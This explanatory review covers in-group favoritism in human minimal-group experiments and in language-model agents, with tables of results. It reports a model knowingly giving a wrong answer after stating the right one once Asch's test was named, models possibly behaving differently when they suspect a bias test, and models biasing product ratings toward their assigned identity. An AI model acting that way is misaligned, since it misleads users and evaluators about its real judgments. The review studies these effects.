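In a dictator game, one person divides money and the other must accept the division. The recipient can't repay a favor, so social identity theory explains the in-group advantage of 0.19 better than a deliberate attempt to earn something back does. The advantage more than doubled when people depended on each other. It was also stronger when both players knew each other's groups than when only one did, and when they chose at the same time rather than in turn. These differences suggest that reciprocity explains much of the effect, although the studies being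 compared also differed in other ways.

Reciprocity might even explain some favoritism in private. Yamagishi's theory treats cooperation within groups as a habit that people may follow without working out whether it will benefit them this time. Experimental evidence fits a habit that people can overrule. *Time Pressure and In-group Favoritism in a Minimal Group Paradigm* (Maeda and Hashimoto, 2020) found clear favoritism in a prisoner's dilemma when people were made to decide intuitively, but it disappeared when they were made to think about the decision, either rationally or with empathy for the other player.

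But this version of the theory is harder to test. If favoritism disappears when the recipient doesn't know the decider's group, that supports reciprocity. If favoritism continues, a supporter can say that the habit persists where it no longer brings rewards. To make the theory testable, its supporters have to specify in advance when people will notice that nobody can reward them.

### Expecting cooperation

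A person may also cooperate more with in-group members simply because they seem more likely to cooperate in return. Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues (2026) tested this with a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best response to a partner who cooperates. If both players chose A (cooperating), each received 200 yen. A player who chose B received 100 yen whatever the partner did, and a player who chose A while the partner chose B received nothing.

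If *q* is the chance that the partner chooses A, then

average payment for choosing A = 200*q*, and for choosing B = 100.

Choosing A has the higher expected payoff whenever *q*, the chance that the partner chooses A, is above one half. Someone who thinks an in-group member has a 60% chance of choosing A and an out-group member a 40% chance should choose A with the first and B with the second. That person would look biased, despite caring equally about both partners.

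The researchers recruited people online in Japan and told them all that they belonged to the Klee group. Each of the 287 people in the final sample played once with a Klee member, once with a Kandinsky member, and once with a stranger whose group they didn't know. After each choice, they predicted what their partner would do.

| Partner | People who cooperated | People who expected the partner to cooperate |
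|---|---|---|
| In-group member | 78% | 81% |
| Stranger of unknown group | 71% | 71% |
| Out-group member | 66% | 67% |

People who expected more cooperation from the in-group than from the out-group were far more likely to favor the in-group themselves. This remained true after the researchers accounted for how generous each person was toward the different groups in a separate task. That generosity didn't predict favoritism in the game. But people predicted others' cooperation after making their own choices, so they may have adjusted their predictions to justify those choices.

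It's also unclear why anyone would expect more from people who supposedly liked the same painter. According to reciprocity theory, the expectation comes from long experience of group life, perhaps over human evolution. It may also come from self-projection, because someone who plans to cooperate and assumes that in-group members are similar to them will expect those members to cooperate too. The two explanations could therefore be parts of one process.

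Some evidence doesn't support the explanation based on expectations. Everett and colleagues describe research by Simpson in which people gave more weight to fellow group members' payoffs, and their expectations of those members didn't explain the favoritism. They also discuss evidence that people who identify more strongly with a group cooperate more with it. This fits social identity theory, although such people might also have more confidence in the other members.

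Norms also have some influence. In *Minimal Group Effect*, Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas summarize a review by Pechar and Kranton (2017) of more than four decades of experiments. Favoritism tended to increase when researchers prompted people to think about loyalty or competition, and to decrease when they emphasized equality. It also increased when people thought they had chosen their group or shared a common fate with its members. Those last two results are easier to explain by identity or dependence on the group than by a general rule.

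Dunham (2018) argues in *Mere Membership* that minimal-group biases are a problem for theories that trace bias to messages people hear about particular groups, because nobody has heard anything about a group an experimenter has just invented. Learning could still play a part. A child could learn the general rule "support your own side" and apply it to a new group, and a language model might learn the same rule from text.

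### How reliable the effect is

Many laboratories have found the minimal-group effect, but some have not. After one team failed to find it, researchers with conflicting results designed an experiment together, which is known as an adversarial collaboration. In *Addressing Replicability Concerns via Adversarial Collaboration*, Kerr and colleagues (2017) describe the data they collected in 1993 from 412 students in the United States and Australia.

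The researchers randomly assigned the students to groups and had them divide points with Tajfel's matrices. They wanted to know whether the earlier disagreement could be explained by whether students were alone or with others, whether instructions were spoken or written, or which country the students lived in. These details matter for the competing explanations. For example, if favoritism depended on the presence of other people, that would point to reputation or social pressure, because being alone doesn't change which group a student belongs to.

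The number of groups may also affect whether people discriminate. *The minimal group paradigm* reports an experiment that found no discrimination when people were divided into three minimal groups instead of two. The researchers call the result preliminary, and suggest that having two groups makes it easier to think in terms of "us" and "them". If the result holds up, it contradicts the common claim that putting people into categories is always enough to make them discriminate.

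Most of the experiments also used students from a few wealthy countries. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe research by Falk and colleagues (2014) in which Americans showed more favoritism than Japanese participants did. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) found in-group favoritism in all 20 countries they studied, so the basic effect is not confined to British schoolboys, but its strength varied by country. A country's individualism and government effectiveness helped predict how strong the favoritism was, sometimes in the opposite direction from what earlier theories had suggested.

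### Favoring a group without wishing to harm another

When someone gives more to the in-group than to the out-group, they may want to help the in-group, hurt the out-group, or both. The difference between the two payments can't show which, because raising one payment widens the gap as much as lowering the other. Even choosing 7 for the in-group and 1 for the out-group in Tajfel's matrix doesn't prove hostility, because the decider may only want the in-group to get more than the out-group.

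Halevy and colleagues designed a game that separates these motives. Players in two groups each receive some money, which they can keep or contribute to one of two pools. A contribution to the within-group pool gives one unit to every member of the contributor's group and doesn't affect the other group. A contribution to the between-group pool gives the same benefit to the contributor's group but also takes one unit from every member of the other group. Someone who only wants to help their group has no reason to choose the between-group pool. Choosing it indicates a wish either to hurt the other group or to get further ahead of it.

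Experiments generally find much more evidence of people helping their own group than of people harming the other group. Balliet and colleagues concluded that discrimination in cooperation came from favoring the in-group, not from treating the out-group especially badly. Hostility is more likely between groups with a history of conflict, which minimal groups by definition don't have.

People may also discriminate less when they distribute something unpleasant. In several experiments, participants favored their own group more when giving out money than when giving out fines. Other experiments haven't found this difference, and the boys in Tajfel's experiments also favored their own group when they gave out penalties.

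To tell whether people treat an out-group badly, researchers need to compare its members with someone who has no known group. Imagawa and colleagues did this in their stag hunt. Participants cooperated 7 percentage points more with in-group members than with someone of no known group, and 5 points less with out-group members. The researchers hadn't expected the lower cooperation with the out-group, which doesn't fit the idea that people treat out-group members like any other outsider.

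Still, the result isn't good evidence of ill will. People also expected less cooperation from the out-group, and choosing B protected them from ending up with nothing. Choosing B took nothing the partner already had, although it denied a cooperating partner the 200 yen. The researchers warn that the result could be due to chance, since earlier experiments have rarely found it.

Favoritism can do harm without hostility. If two equally qualified people apply for one job and the employer favors the in-group applicant, the other does not get the job, even if the employer wishes that person well.

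## What arbitrary group labels do to language models

Tajfel's schoolboys had never heard of the groups the experimenters put them in. An invented group may be equally new to a language model, but the model has learned from a great deal of text in which people praise their own side and complain about others. Its training text probably also includes descriptions of Tajfel's experiments. If a model favors its own group in a similar test, it could be repeating a pattern from human writing, imitating the participants in an experiment it recognizes, or responding to how the other members have behaved.

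### "We are" and "They are"

Hu and colleagues looked for in-group favoritism in sentences that began with "We are" or "They are". They had each of 77 models write 2,000 of these sentences, then used a separate program to classify them as positive, neutral or negative. In the 56 models that could simply continue the opening words, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In human sentences from web text that developers commonly use for training, the corresponding increases were 68% and 70%.

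Savcisens (2025) concluded in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group* that the models had probably absorbed these prejudices from their training data. Another experiment by Hu and colleagues supports this. They gave three families of older models extra training on posts by American Republicans and Democrats, and the two figures rose from 86% and 83% to 361% and 550%. They also trained a small GPT-2 model on the same posts after removing the positive sentences about the in-group and the negative ones about the out-group. That model ended up about as biased as before the extra training, or less.

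People also write this way to chatbots. According to Tech Policy Press' *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias*, the figures for users in two large collections of conversations were 86% and 158%. Models trained on such conversations could therefore absorb the bias again, although Hu and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences generally showed less of it.

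However, these sentences are weak evidence about minimal groups, because "We are" doesn't name a group and "They are" can refer to anything from rival voters to shoes. The models also had nothing to decide, and a model that writes warmly about "us" won't necessarily give "us" more money.

### Small preferences over 500 turns

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, ran simulations with 20 agents each, half arbitrarily labeled Kappa and half Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent chose how to treat another picked at random. It could compliment, cooperate with, criticize or gossip about the other agent, offer it an alliance, or do something neutral. Each choice changed a trust score that ranged from 0 to 1. Cooperating, for example, added 0.20.

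Lee tested six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. With all six, agents treated their own group better when they could see each other's labels, but favored neither group when they couldn't. When labels were visible, the average change in trust per turn was 0.011 to 0.054 higher for in-group members, and final trust was 0.014 to 0.100 higher.

The final gap depends heavily on the rules of the simulation. Friendly actions raised trust on both sides, and each prompt included the current trust scores, so an early preference could reinforce itself. The gap was still growing after 500 turns.

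Lee also tested whether scarcity makes favoritism worse, as Sherif's work on competition between groups suggests. Each agent could cooperate or offer an alliance at most twice in total in every ten of its turns. Favoritism fell in all six models, from 0.100 to 0.062 in Qwen3 and to about zero in OLMo. Some of the decrease may be an arithmetic effect of the limit, which restricted cooperation, the action that raises trust most.

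After the first few turns, an agent in this simulation had both a label and a record of past treatment to go on, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

### Giving points away and keeping them

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, separated the two. Each of Chen's societies usually had eight agents, all running on the same model, in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. A log recorded what the agent had given and received and which group everyone belonged to. Chen then asked each agent to make further one-time divisions, sometimes without the labels or the log, and calculated:

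favoritism = points for the in-group member − points for the out-group member

label effect = favoritism with labels − favoritism without them, when the agent sees no history

history effect = favoritism with labels and history − favoritism with labels alone

The task had two versions. In the free task, the agent had to give away all ten points, and the prompt stated that it would receive nothing either way. In the costly task, the agent could keep some or all of the points.

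Chen ran both on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. These are the results for eight of them, in points:

| Model | Label effect, free task | Label effect, costly task | History effect, free task | History effect, costly task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.80 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 2.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
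| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models had a label effect of more than 3 points in the free task. Their median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when giving had a cost. GPT-6 Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 showed almost no label effect in either version, because they nearly always split the points evenly.

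Chen concludes that the large label effect is mostly an artifact of a task in which the agent has no other use for the points. But that task is the closer copy of Tajfel's original experiment, in which the boys couldn't keep any money either. Chen's result does show that a large effect in this task doesn't predict an equally large one when the agent has another use for the points. Even then, the other use is only an instruction in a prompt, since a model can't spend points.

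The fall from 6 points to 2 also exaggerates how much the label effect shrinks, because an agent that keeps some points has fewer to divide and so can't show as large a gap. In the free task, favoritism of 6 means that the in-group member gets 8 points and the out-group member gets 2. When Chen added the option to keep points to the free prompt, the agent kept about four and the label effect was about 2.6. If the agent favored neither side without labels, it gave about 4.3 points to the in-group member and 1.7 to the other, so the in-group member's share of the points given away fell only from 80% to 72%.

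The same arithmetic makes the history effect look larger. Without a history, agents in the costly task kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, depending on the model. With a history, all but two of the OpenAI models kept less than 3. If two agents both give the out-group nothing, one that keeps seven points and gives the in-group three scores 3 for favoritism, and one that gives the in-group all ten scores 10. Some of the history effect is therefore greater generosity, which happens to benefit the in-group.

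### What the agents had seen

If models simply become attached to their group over time, how long an agent has belonged to the group should matter more than what the group does. Chen tested this by replacing the real log with scripts. In one, each group favored itself for ten rounds. In another, everyone split the points evenly. In a third, the agent's own group favored the other group. In a fourth, each group favored itself, but the in-group member in the test had been stingy to the agent and the out-group member had been generous.

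The agents then divided points in the costly task. Negative numbers mean that they favored the out-group.

| Model | Own group favored itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favored the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o | 5.77 | 0.47 | −5.28 | −1.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
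| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All eighteen models favored the out-group after seeing their own group do so, which is strong evidence against a fixed loyalty to the in-group. Greater generosity can't explain the result, since it alone wouldn't change which side gets more. When an individual's record conflicted with the group pattern, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favored the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favored the stingy insider.

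The scripts also explain why Astra split evenly in a society of its own copies. It opened its games with even splits, so it saw nothing else there. When a script showed groups favoring themselves, Astra favored its own group too. Showing it only its own past choices from that script produced favoritism of 0.23, while showing it only the other agents' choices produced 4.96. Astra therefore might not stay fair among agents that favor their own groups.

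Opus 5.5 responded differently. It gave more to the out-group after seeing its own group do so, and it rewarded the generous outsider. But it hardly favored its own group, even after ten rounds in which each group favored itself. Its training may have made it reluctant to favor its own side, though Chen's experiments can't show where the reluctance came from.

Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behavior they have observed. For most of the OpenAI models, however, that behavior includes their own. GPT-4.1-mini's favoritism was 5.07 when it saw only its own past choices and 4.21 when it saw only everyone else's. An agent that repeats its own choices is being consistent, which isn't quite the same as conforming to a group. It may also just be continuing a pattern in the prompt, as language models learn to do.

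*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* describes another way experience can create bias. Language models assigned tasks to members of different groups and ended up dividing the work less fairly than people did, with newer and larger models doing worse. This happened because the models explored too little. If the first member of a group does badly at a task and the model stops giving that task to the group, it gets no further results that could show the first was bad luck. Bias can therefore arise from too little evidence about the groups, without any example of favoritism to copy.

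### Recognizing the member or the group

After a history of self-favoring, models often continued to favor in-group members even when Chen hid the labels. The agents still knew the candidates as A3 or A7 and could look up their groups in the log, so this result doesn't by itself show a lasting group bias. When Chen gave the same candidates new random names, favoritism without labels fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. In Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 6.58 to 0.11.

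With the labels visible, the new names made no real difference in 11 of the 15. The agents also favored candidates who carried their group's label but had never appeared in the game. An agent can thus use either a familiar name or a label to connect a candidate to past behavior, but it needs at least one of them.

Chen also hid the labels in the tests with scripts, so after a history of even splits, the models had no reason to prefer one familiar name to another. Their near-zero favoritism doesn't show that a visible label would have had no effect. When Chen showed the labels in the test with the stingy insider, some midsized models moved back toward their own group. In most models, the label alone seems to cause modest favoritism, which the behavior the models have seen can strengthen, cancel or reverse.

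Chen's paper is a preprint from October 2026, too recent for anyone to have replicated independently. It covers about 4,400 societies and 3.3 million model calls, but agents in one society share a history, so they don't count as independent. Most comparisons rest on four to eight societies per model and condition. That is probably enough to establish an effect of 8 points, but small differences between models are less reliable.

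Prompt wording is a bigger concern. When Chen rewrote the costly task in plain prose, GPT-4.1-mini's history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10. Nine of the stronger models kept an effect of more than 2 points under all four wordings. In the free task, changing the wording moved the label effect by 3 to 5 points, so we can learn little about a model from a single percentage or score on that task.

### Refusals and famous experiments

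Some models refuse to divide resources between groups at all. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked gpt-oss-120B to do this. Half the prompts used Tajfel's Klee and Kandinsky groups, and half used groups with nonsense names, assigned by a coin flip. Some prompts named the experiment, while others presented it as a routine task. Some also gave the model a persona, either an agreeable character who valued group harmony or a skeptical one who was comfortable disagreeing with others.

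The table gives the percentage of refusals in each condition, out of 160 attempts.

| Groups | Prompt named the experiment | No persona | Agreeable persona | Skeptical persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | No | 14.4 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Klee and Kandinsky | Yes | 23.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Invented | No | 19.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Invented | Yes | 10.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Bose treats the refusals as the main finding. When the model did answer prompts that named the experiment, it gave the in-group a lead of roughly 13% to 25% of the points, or about 8% with the skeptical persona. But these averages leave out the refusals, and the model may have refused in the cases where it would have been most or least biased.

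Suppose the model refuses 38 of 160 requests and gives the in-group an average lead of 22% in the other 122. If it would have split the points evenly in the refused cases, the average over all 160 requests is about 17%. If it would have given everything to the in-group, the average is about 41%. A difference of a few percentage points between two conditions therefore means little when their refusal rates are 2% and 24%.

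Refusals can also go unnoticed. Bose's program first counted them as unreadable because they contained curly apostrophes that it didn't recognize. Researchers who discard unreadable answers may therefore be discarding refusals too.

Naming the experiment had a much stronger effect in Bose's version of Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer before the participant replies. gpt-oss-120B never followed the others when the test was unnamed, but did so 83.3% of the time when it was named, sometimes stating the correct answer and then deliberately giving the wrong one. Naming the test had no effect on two Llama models. But when Bose also gave the larger one the agreeable persona, it conformed 46.2% of the time with the textbook task and only 3.8% with invented symbols, which suggests it was relying on what it had learned about the original.

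A model could favor its own group because it knows that participants in minimal-group experiments do. Or it could split points evenly between the groups because it suspects that someone is testing it for bias. Either way, the experimenter would learn how the model responds to a famous experiment, but not how it assigns work to other agents.

Chen's reversed histories partly answer this worry. A model that was reciting Tajfel's results would favor its own group whatever the others did, and none of the eighteen models did that. Astra probably didn't split points evenly just to pass a test either, since it readily took sides after seeing others do so. But this evidence doesn't apply to the label effect in the free task, which has no history and closely resembles the textbook version. Nobody appears to have varied whether models recognize the experiment in Chen's costly task.

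### Similar personas are a different cue

In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) used similar and dissimilar personas instead of arbitrary groups. They gave a model a persona, such as a software engineer who values logical reasoning, and had it answer a multiple-choice question. They then showed it answers from two other agents, one with a similar persona and one with a different one, and asked the question again.

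When both of the other agents were wrong, models more often adopted the answer of the agent whose persona was more like their own. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, GPT-4o's preference for that agent's answer grew from 4.3 percentage points when the two personas were about equally similar to its own to 20.8 when they differed most in similarity. For Qwen3-8B, it grew from zero to 35.5. At the largest gap, GPT-4o got 87.0% of questions right when the similar agent had the correct answer and 58.0% when the dissimilar one did. Hiding the other agents' personas brought the preference close to zero.

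Lei and colleagues present this as an adaptation of the minimal-group experiments, but personas have content, so the groups are no longer minimal. In one of their examples, the similar agent is a data scientist who emphasizes analytical thinking, and the other is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. An engineer might reasonably trust the data scientist more on a technical question. The researchers used many different personas, so the similar agent wouldn't always have been the better expert. But the model may also just have been playing its part well, since people often trust others who share their background.

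Billig and Tajfel tested similarity and group membership separately. An equivalent test for models would give two agents identical personas and different arbitrary labels, then different personas and the same label. Until someone runs that test, Lei and colleagues' results are evidence that models trust similar characters, but only weak evidence about the effect of arbitrary groups.

Values are an even stronger cue. In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) told older models, including GPT-3.5, to play someone who strongly valued either individualism or collectivism. The persona made the models reject the opposing values about three times as much as it made them embrace their own. People usually favor the in-group more than they harm the out-group. This apparently important difference may come from the instruction, which told the models to put one set of values far above the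 other. They may have had little room to agree more with values they already endorsed, and rejecting the alternative was an obvious way to comply.

### Which human explanation fits best

Norms match Chen's results most closely, but most of the models seem to follow whatever rule the agents around them are following rather than a general rule about how to treat out-groups. A general rule may still account for the modest label effect in the costly task when the agent has seen no history, since it then has no behavior to conform to. Models could have learned such a rule from the kind of text that Hu and colleagues studied.

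Reciprocity is harder to separate from conformity than Chen's conclusion suggests. When each group favors itself, an agent's own group is also the group that has treated it well, so copying its members and repaying them lead to the same choice. The eleven models that rewarded a generous outsider went against the group pattern to repay an individual. People in the experiment by Locksley and colleagues also responded to how each group had treated them.

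In one of Chen's further experiments, meant to tell the two apart, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the rest went along. Afterward, the offenders apologized, the offenders returned the points, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nothing happened. The reprimand did the most to restore the agents' stated identification with the group in 14 of 15 models. If the agents cared mainly about repayment, returning the points should have worked best. Terra's favoritism toward its group ended at 9.3 after a reprimand, 6.9 after the offenders returned the points, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 after nothing.

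Chen takes this as support for conformity, because the agent learns the group's norm from a reprimand. But a reprimand also helps the victim, who might want to repay the members who stood up for it. In another test, Chen expected conformity to make agents more generous to the whole group after one member won a prize and shared it, but it didn't. Chen's explanation, which may be right but was offered only after the result, is that a single member's act doesn't establish a norm.

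Hiding the decider's group from the recipient, as Jin and Yamagishi did with people, would help distinguish reciprocity from conformity as the reason agents favor their own group. If agents then favored their group less, that would suggest they had expected something in return. Agents that were only conforming would have no reason to change, unless they had watched others behave differently in private.

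The evidence for something like social identity is mixed. When Chen gave three groups unequal wealth and let agents change groups for free, almost none of them left, even to join a richer group. In 8 of the 15 models, no agent switched. The agents mostly explained staying by pointing out that their group had returned their support, so staying may not show loyalty. After Chen scripted a move to another group, 14 of the 15 models favored strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one. Terra, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 usually still stated a preference for belonging to their old group while giving their points to the new one, so a model's stated loyalties are a poor guide to how it will treat strangers. People also adopt arbitrary groups quickly, so the models' quick switch doesn't rule out a social identity.

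Self-projection, the idea that people think well of a new group because they think well of themselves, has had no real test in language models. Chen's societies aren't suited to testing it because every agent ran on the same model, so an agent would have been equally right to expect members of either group to be like itself.

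## Whether models treat AI as their own group

A label like Kappa or Gold tells a model nothing about the group's members. "AI" is different, because it truly describes the model, and the training text contains a great deal about it. A model might therefore treat other AIs as its own group without anyone assigning it to one. That explanation of counterpart favoritism has three premises:

- The model classes itself as an AI.
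- It classes the other party as an AI.
- It favors the other party because they belong to the same group.

A model can favor AI without treating AI as its own group. For example, a selling agent might offer an AI buyer a better price only because it expects software to compare every offer on the market. It would then make the same offer even if it believed it was human.

### The identity a model is given

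A chatbot will usually say it is an AI if asked. It's harder to test whether this self-description affects how the chatbot judges others, because an experimenter can't easily remove it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) managed to remove a narrower part of a model's identity, its name.

Researchers gave models two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, and asked them to write one of the names after each word. A score of 1 means the model gave its own name to every good word and its rival's to every bad one, and 0.5 means no preference. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged between 0.87 and 0.98. But GPT-4o showed no preference when the researchers used it through its API, probably because the website adds hidden instructions that include the model's name and the API doesn't.

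The researchers then added a single line that told the model which model it was, sometimes falsely:

| What the researchers told GPT-4o | Preference for GPT over Gemini | Preference for GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| It is ChatGPT | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| It is the rival | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The preference followed the name in the prompt, even when that name was Kingo, an invented model. It also extended to the company that had supposedly built the model.

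Some experiments involved more practical judgments. In one, the researchers posed as an executive and asked GPT-4o to rate a security product on a seven-point scale. When assigned the ChatGPT identity, GPT-4o rated the product 5.74 if it ran on GPT and 5.62 if it ran on Gemini. When assigned the Gemini identity, it rated the GPT version 5.60 and the Gemini version 5.88. The models significantly favored the side that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 such comparisons, which also covered medical chatbots and job candidates who praised one model. Most of the differences were less than a quarter of a point.

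The bias might come from a model playing the part it was given. Lehr and colleagues argue against this explanation because telling the models to be neutral barely reduced the bias, and models with no assigned name still linked words like "me" with good words. Neither argument is decisive. A model can claim to be neutral while playing ChatGPT, and the link between "me" and good words could come from the training text, since people tend to write favorably about themselves.

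These experiments show that what a model takes itself to be can change its judgments, as the first premise requires. The models favored themselves and their supposed makers, but the rivals were also AIs, so the experiments could not show whether a model would favor a rival AI over a person.

### Agents facing a group of humans

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested the division the analogy requires, between AI and humans. They had 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini divide points using 13-column matrices much like Tajfel's. In one condition, they randomly split the agents into two groups. In the other, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans.

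Column 7 was the even choice, and lower columns gave more to the in-group member and less to the out-group member. In one matrix, for example, column 7 gave both recipients 12 points, column 4 gave them 15 and 9, and column 1 gave them 18 and 6. The matrices differed in how much the out-group member lost for each point the in-group member gained. These are the average columns the agents chose:

| Out-group member's loss | Other group made up of agents | Other group described as human |
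|---|---|---|
| About twice the in-group member's gain | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal to the gain | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half the gain | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients belonged to the same group, the averages stayed between 6.5 and 7.1. The agents clearly favored their own group over another group of agents, especially when the other side lost little by it, but they treated their own group and humans about as evenly as two members of one group. This even treatment depended on the agents believing that the other party was human, and it weakened when they had reason to doubt it.

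The agents discriminated only against other agents. Despite the paper's title, this result counts against the idea that AIs favor AIs. If the agents had regarded AI as their in-group, they should have shown the most favoritism in the human condition, where the group boundary also separated machines from people.

The experiment also doesn't establish the first premise. Each agent's profile described it as a pupil at a boarding school and didn't mention that it was an AI. One agent explained an extreme choice by saying that it wanted to reward "my classmate in Group A", so its in-group was half of a school. Describing the other group as human may even have given these "students" something in common with it.

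Wang and colleagues think the agents had learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which overrode their usual favoritism. That's plausible, since developers train models to be considerate toward people. But the mention of humans might also have made the task look like a test of fairness. A third condition that described the other group as something else, such as teachers, would have shown whether any added description had the same effect. The experiment also used only one small model.

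### Following a wrong majority

In a second experiment, models were told explicitly that they were AIs. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on nine tasks, mostly science and logic questions. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly on its own. They then showed the model each question again, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants, and counted how often it switched to that answer.

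With no labels, the models switched 13.3% of the time. In the AI version, the prompt described the model as an AI assistant and the other participants as either "AI assistants like you" or humans. In the family version, a Llama model, for instance, saw answers from Llama or GPT models. In the third version, the researchers assigned the model to Group Blue and the others to Group Blue or Group Green.

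| Labels | Switched to a wrong majority from own group | Switched to a wrong majority from other group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 |
| Own model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 |
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 |

Soffer and colleagues say the boundary between AI and humans produced the strongest in-group favoritism of the three. The AI label did raise conformity the most compared with no label. But the gap in conformity between the two majorities was smallest for AI and humans, because the models conformed to a human majority almost as often as to an unlabeled one (11.8% versus 13.3%, not a significant difference). The models may also have assumed that unlabeled participants were human, so the human label would have added no information.

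The rise for a majority from the model's own family wasn't statistically significant either, largely because of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. It followed unlabeled majorities far more often than the other models did, and adding any of the labels lowered that rate. Without this model, the rise was 4.4 points and clearly significant.

In a further test, one of the seven participants gave the correct answer. People in Asch's conformity experiments followed the majority much less often when they had such an ally. The models didn't, and they followed a wrong majority from their own group more often when the ally came from the other group (21.4% of the time, averaged over the three kinds of label) than when there was no ally (16.7%). The increase was smallest when the ally was human, but a person who corrects several AIs could still make another AI more likely to repeat their mistake.

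These effects may be smaller in current systems. Most of the 12 models date from 2024, and all had to answer immediately. When the researchers asked them to reason first, the unlabeled rate fell to 6.7% and most label effects became too small to detect, though a small color effect remained.

This experiment comes closest to satisfying all three premises because the prompt supplied the first two, but it doesn't establish the third. A model might follow a majority of AIs because it reasonably expects them to do better than an average person on science and logic questions. Expected accuracy can't explain the effect of the colors, because nobody has a reason to think that Blue participants know more science than Green ones.

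### Mixed teams that split by label

If being an AI were enough to unite agents, an all-AI team should work as one group. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested teams of 9, 12 or 25 agents running on models from three to five families, including Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. In one game, the team had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In another, agents voted to remove one another until only a few were left. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. The team succeeded or failed together, so agents gained nothing by supporting their own model family.

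The researchers used the messages and votes to identify clusters of agents that tended to persuade one another to make the same choice. They scored how closely these clusters matched the families, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 when the agents weren't shown one another's families, and from 0.24 to 0.76 when they were.

To test whether the agents were responding to the labels or to something they recognized in one another's writing, the researchers gave them false family names. The clusters still followed the labels, with scores of 0.18 to 0.69, and mostly had little to do with the models' true families. Color names such as teal and coral also split the teams, so company reputations can't fully explain the clustering.

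The researchers also measured how predictable each message was to the models that received it. Messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable, with or without labels. This difference depended on the sender's true family, but the tendency to adopt another agent's vote depended on the family announced for it. So in this setting, a familiar style alone didn't lead the agents to form groups. Either they didn't work out who was related to them, or they didn't act on it.

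Content favoritism is hard to explain by group membership because the judges in the experiments by Laurito and colleagues saw no labels. They would have had to recognize machine text on their own. That is more plausible for the best 2026 models, which can usually recognize it when asked, but it's unknown whether they do so while judging.

On average, labeled teams needed 30% more rounds and generated 55% more tokens to reach a decision than unlabeled teams, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. When the researchers gave teams difficult science questions and counted the elected leader's answer as the team's, labels reduced the rate of correct answers by about a tenth.

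These results can be explained without loyalty. When nine agents have to agree on a leader and know almost nothing about one another, a label gives them an obvious place to start. But if each family starts with its own members, the team has several competing starting points, which could explain why labels slowed it down.

The agents split even though they were all AIs, which suggests that a model's in-group depends mainly on the distinctions in its prompt. They may still be able to treat AI as a group, since people also belong to several groups at once. Two neighbors, for example, may support rival football clubs but the same national team.

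### When the AI label counts against a text

*The human-authorship halo* found that models were less likely to choose a passage when it was labeled as AI-written, the opposite of what we would expect if they favored AI authors for being AI. The researchers took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one incident in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which version better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels naming GPT-4 and Queneau, and some saw the labels reversed.

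People chose the AI version 13.7 percentage points more often when the labels were reversed than when they were correct. For the models, the difference was 34.3 points, and all 13 favored the human label. Queneau's name gave his version some extra prestige, but plain labels also had a substantial effect.

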